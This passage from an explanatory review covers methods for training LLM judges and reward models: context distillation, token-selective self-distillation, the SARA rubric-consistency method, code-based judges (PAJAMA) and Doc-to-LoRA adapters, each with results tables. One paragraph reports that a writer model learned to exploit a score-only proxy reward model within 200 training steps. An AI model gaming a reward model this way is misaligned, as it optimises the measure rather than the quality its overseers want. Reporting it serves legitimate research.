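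| What the proxy reward model learned from | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original grading prompt) | 8% |
| A rubric in its prompt, based on the expert's comments | Up to 35% |
| Examples of the expert's grading in its prompt, chosen for each task | About 35% |
| Context distillation | About 80% |
| Training on the expert's own assessments, same amount of data | About 80% |
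| Training on the expert's own assessments, several times more data | 100% |

Distillation clearly beat the prompts, but the comparison doesn't show that storing information in the weights works better than putting the same information in a prompt. Each rubric was based on ten of the expert's assessments, while distillation used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more in each round.

The result held when the proxy was given the expert's comments without the score. This is useful because human experts often find it easier to say what is wrong with a piece of writing than to score it. A proxy trained only on the scores did much worse, even with far more data, and the writer learned to exploit it within 200 training steps in every round.

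These figures come from one or two runs per method, and Ye and Benton tested context distillation only on stories. The expert was a language model, and another model may learn more easily from its comments than from a person's.

### Training on selected tokens

A teacher's context affects some tokens more than others, and it may be unwise for the student to copy every change. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from response pairs in which people had explained each preference in a sentence or two. The teacher and student were the same model, but only the teacher was given the explanation.

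For every token in the student's judgment, they compared how uncertain the two models were about what should come next:

ΔH = H(student) − H(teacher)

H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. A positive ΔH means that the explanation made the teacher more certain. In one example, the explanation contained the words "correctly includes", and the teacher put 97% of its probability on "Correctness" as the next criterion, while the student had spread its probability over several. A negative ΔH means that the explanation made the teacher less certain. In a story-writing task, the student put 83% of its probability on "Originality" as the next criterion, but the explanation stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over "Correctness", "Error", "Fidelity" and others.

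Hong and colleagues think that ordinary distillation does worse because tokens of the first kind teach the student to repeat one particular wording. Tokens of the second kind keep several suitable criteria in play. They therefore dropped the 70% of tokens with the highest ΔH and trained on the rest. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
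|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| Distillation on all tokens | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Distillation on the 30% of tokens with the lowest ΔH | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Distillation on the 30% with the highest ΔH | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Distillation on a random 30% | 77.8% | 79.6% |

Selecting tokens by low ΔH gave the best result at both sizes. Selecting them at random didn't help much, so the gain doesn't come only from training on fewer tokens. The judge trained on low-ΔH tokens also used a wider range of criteria than the one trained on all tokens, which fits the explanation.

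The smaller model's results fit the explanation less well. Training only on the supposedly harmful tokens gave 78.4%, slightly better than training on everything. Differences of this size could be noise, because each judge answered each test item once. The explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it.

The gains were largest on tasks where the hard part is deciding what matters. On chat items, the 30B judge scored 80.5% when trained on selected tokens, 76.7% when trained on all tokens and 74.1% when trained by reinforcement learning. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, where correctness decides which answer is better, reinforcement learning was still ahead, at 87.4% against 84.2%. Each of the three judges also picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing. The chosen pieces beat a standard set of answers 63.2% of the time for the judge trained on selected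 tokens, 61.2% for all tokens and 55.6% for reinforcement learning.

The student judge became less accurate when Hong and colleagues replaced the teacher's short explanations with longer rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had written a rubric for each pair, and the rubrics were about 7.7 times as long as the explanations. The 4B judge's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.7% with selected tokens, and from 77.7% to 75.6% with all tokens, which was below the judge that had learned from verdicts alone. They suspect that the rubrics contained criteria that had little to do with why people preferred one response. The rubrics differed from the explanations in content as well as length, so the result doesn't show that length caused the drop.

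### A teacher that sees less

In all of these studies, the context was supposed to help the teacher. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reverses this arrangement to address a problem that context causes. When a judge applies a whole rubric in one call, the other criteria in the prompt, or even their order, can change its verdict on one criterion. Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

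The remedy, called SARA, gives the student the full rubric and the teacher one criterion at a time. The student writes its assessment of every criterion in a single reply. A program cuts the reply into sections, and the teacher works out how likely it would have been to write each section if it had seen only that criterion. Training then pulls the student towards the teacher. To make the student robust, the training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones from other conversations. The table shows how often the judge gave a criterion the same verdict alone and as part of the full rubric, before and after training:

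| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 60.9% → 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.4% → 91.4% | 72.0% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 76.8% → 90.0% | 72.2% → 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 70.1% → 83.6% |

Agreement rose in every case except for the largest judge on HealthBench. The study also reports that before training, Qwen3-32B gave fully consistent verdicts on only 36% of HealthBench conversations. This low rate is compatible with high agreement on individual criteria, because a judge that agrees with itself on 88.7% of criteria will agree on all of ten criteria only about 30% of the time if its changes are independent.

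A simpler method did about as well as SARA. On ResearchQA, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on its own one-criterion assessments, joined into a single reply, raised agreement to 90.9%, compared with 90.0% for SARA. SARA's advantage was that training changed the judge's one-criterion verdicts less.

SARA's main weakness is that it treats the verdict on a single criterion as correct, though agreeing with that verdict doesn't guarantee accuracy. In role-play tests by Li and colleagues, judging each criterion in a separate call led judges to report problems that weren't there. The SARA study also found that the trained judges' agreement with GPT-4.1 held up, which suggests that the training did no harm, but it didn't compare them with human labels.

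This is the closest any of these studies comes to repairing a judge that context has harmed. None of them takes a judge whose accuracy against human labels fell when it read a user's history or a long document and restores that accuracy by distillation. For raw user history, the experiment would be fairly easy to run on Personalized RewardBench, where the loss has already been measured. The teacher could read the planner's criteria while the student reads the old posts. If the teacher read neither, the student would only learn to ignore the posts.

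### What a student cannot learn

If a judge does worse with a user's old posts in its prompt, a student distilled from that judge will make the same errors, and nothing in the student's prompt will show where they came from. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their training forces the student to copy the teacher's error when the teacher is confidently wrong. Their method also needs the teacher's probability for each token, so commercial models that return only text can't serve as the teacher.

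Some context can't go into the weights of a shared judge because it changes the right verdict from one user to the next. For the two people who ask for an essay on pineapple pizza, a teacher told about the nutrition class gives the nutrition essay a probability of 0.9, and a teacher told about the business competition gives it 0.1. The student is given the same request and the same two essays both times. If the two users are equally common, the student gets closest to both teachers by answering 0.5, which favors neither essay and so helps neither user.

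The same is true of a source document. A student can learn from thousands of examples to check whether an answer goes beyond its source, but not what the next source will contain. The expert's comments in the story experiment were specific to each story, but they could be distilled because they all reflected one standard of good writing. A safety policy or a house style is therefore a much better candidate for distillation than one person's history.

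A developer could train a separate student for each user, but each student would go out of date when that user's preferences changed. The user who once insisted on online courses later accepted hybrid ones, but that user's student would still apply the old rule until someone retrained it.

A retrained model can also learn a shortcut instead of the new rule. Snell and colleagues taught a model to link four tasks to four numbers, then swapped the numbers and distilled again. When each number appeared only with its own kind of input, the model scored 68% with the correct number. When the prompt gave a wrong number, it still scored 61% on the task that matched the input, so it was mostly guessing the task from the input. When every number appeared with all kinds of input, those scores were 70% and 16%. Someone who changes a grading policy should likewise train on items where the old and new policies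 disagree, because the model can't learn the difference from other items.

### Context that changes often

Two other methods make updates cheaper. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) presents the first, PAJAMA, which turns a judge into ordinary computer programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python programs, each scoring a response on one of ten rubrics. PAJAMA keeps the programs that do best on a few hundred labelled pairs and combines their votes.

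Across five sets of preference data, the programs judged 78.1% of pairs correctly. They matched the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter language model and ran 47 times as fast, but GPT-5 Thinking, the strongest judge in the comparison, scored 85.7%. When a 7-billion-parameter model decided the pairs on which the programs had low confidence, accuracy rose to 82.2%, at about twice the speed of using that model for every pair.

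When a rule changes, someone can edit the code without training or rerunning a language model. The edits still need testing. After a coding agent removed bonuses for bullet points and headings, adding such formatting to a response changed the verdict in 13.7% of cases, down from 23.1%. But the response with the extra formatting won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%. Programs are also limited to what code can measure. One program estimates coherence partly from how much the wording changes between sections, which is much simpler than checking whether a source supports a claim.

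In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) work with documents instead of rules. They trained a second network that reads a document once and produces an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights. The model can then answer questions about the document without it in the prompt. Ordinary context distillation took from 40 to over 100 seconds per short passage, while producing the adapter took less than one second.

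| Method | What a change requires | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context distillation | New teacher outputs and more training | Judging and other tasks | Depends on the teacher |
| PAJAMA | An edit to the programs | Judging | 78.1%, against 85.7% for the best LLM judge |
| Doc-to-LoRA | One reading of the new document | Answering questions | 82.5% of the score with the passage in the prompt |

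The last figure comes from a small model, with 2 billion parameters, answering questions about short passages from SQuAD. Charakorn and colleagues did not test judging, which may be harder. A judge of faithfulness has to notice when a claim is missing from the document or differs from it in one detail, and a method that loses nearly a fifth of the score on direct questions could easily lose such details. Taking a document out of the prompt also saves little if the judge will use it only once or twice.
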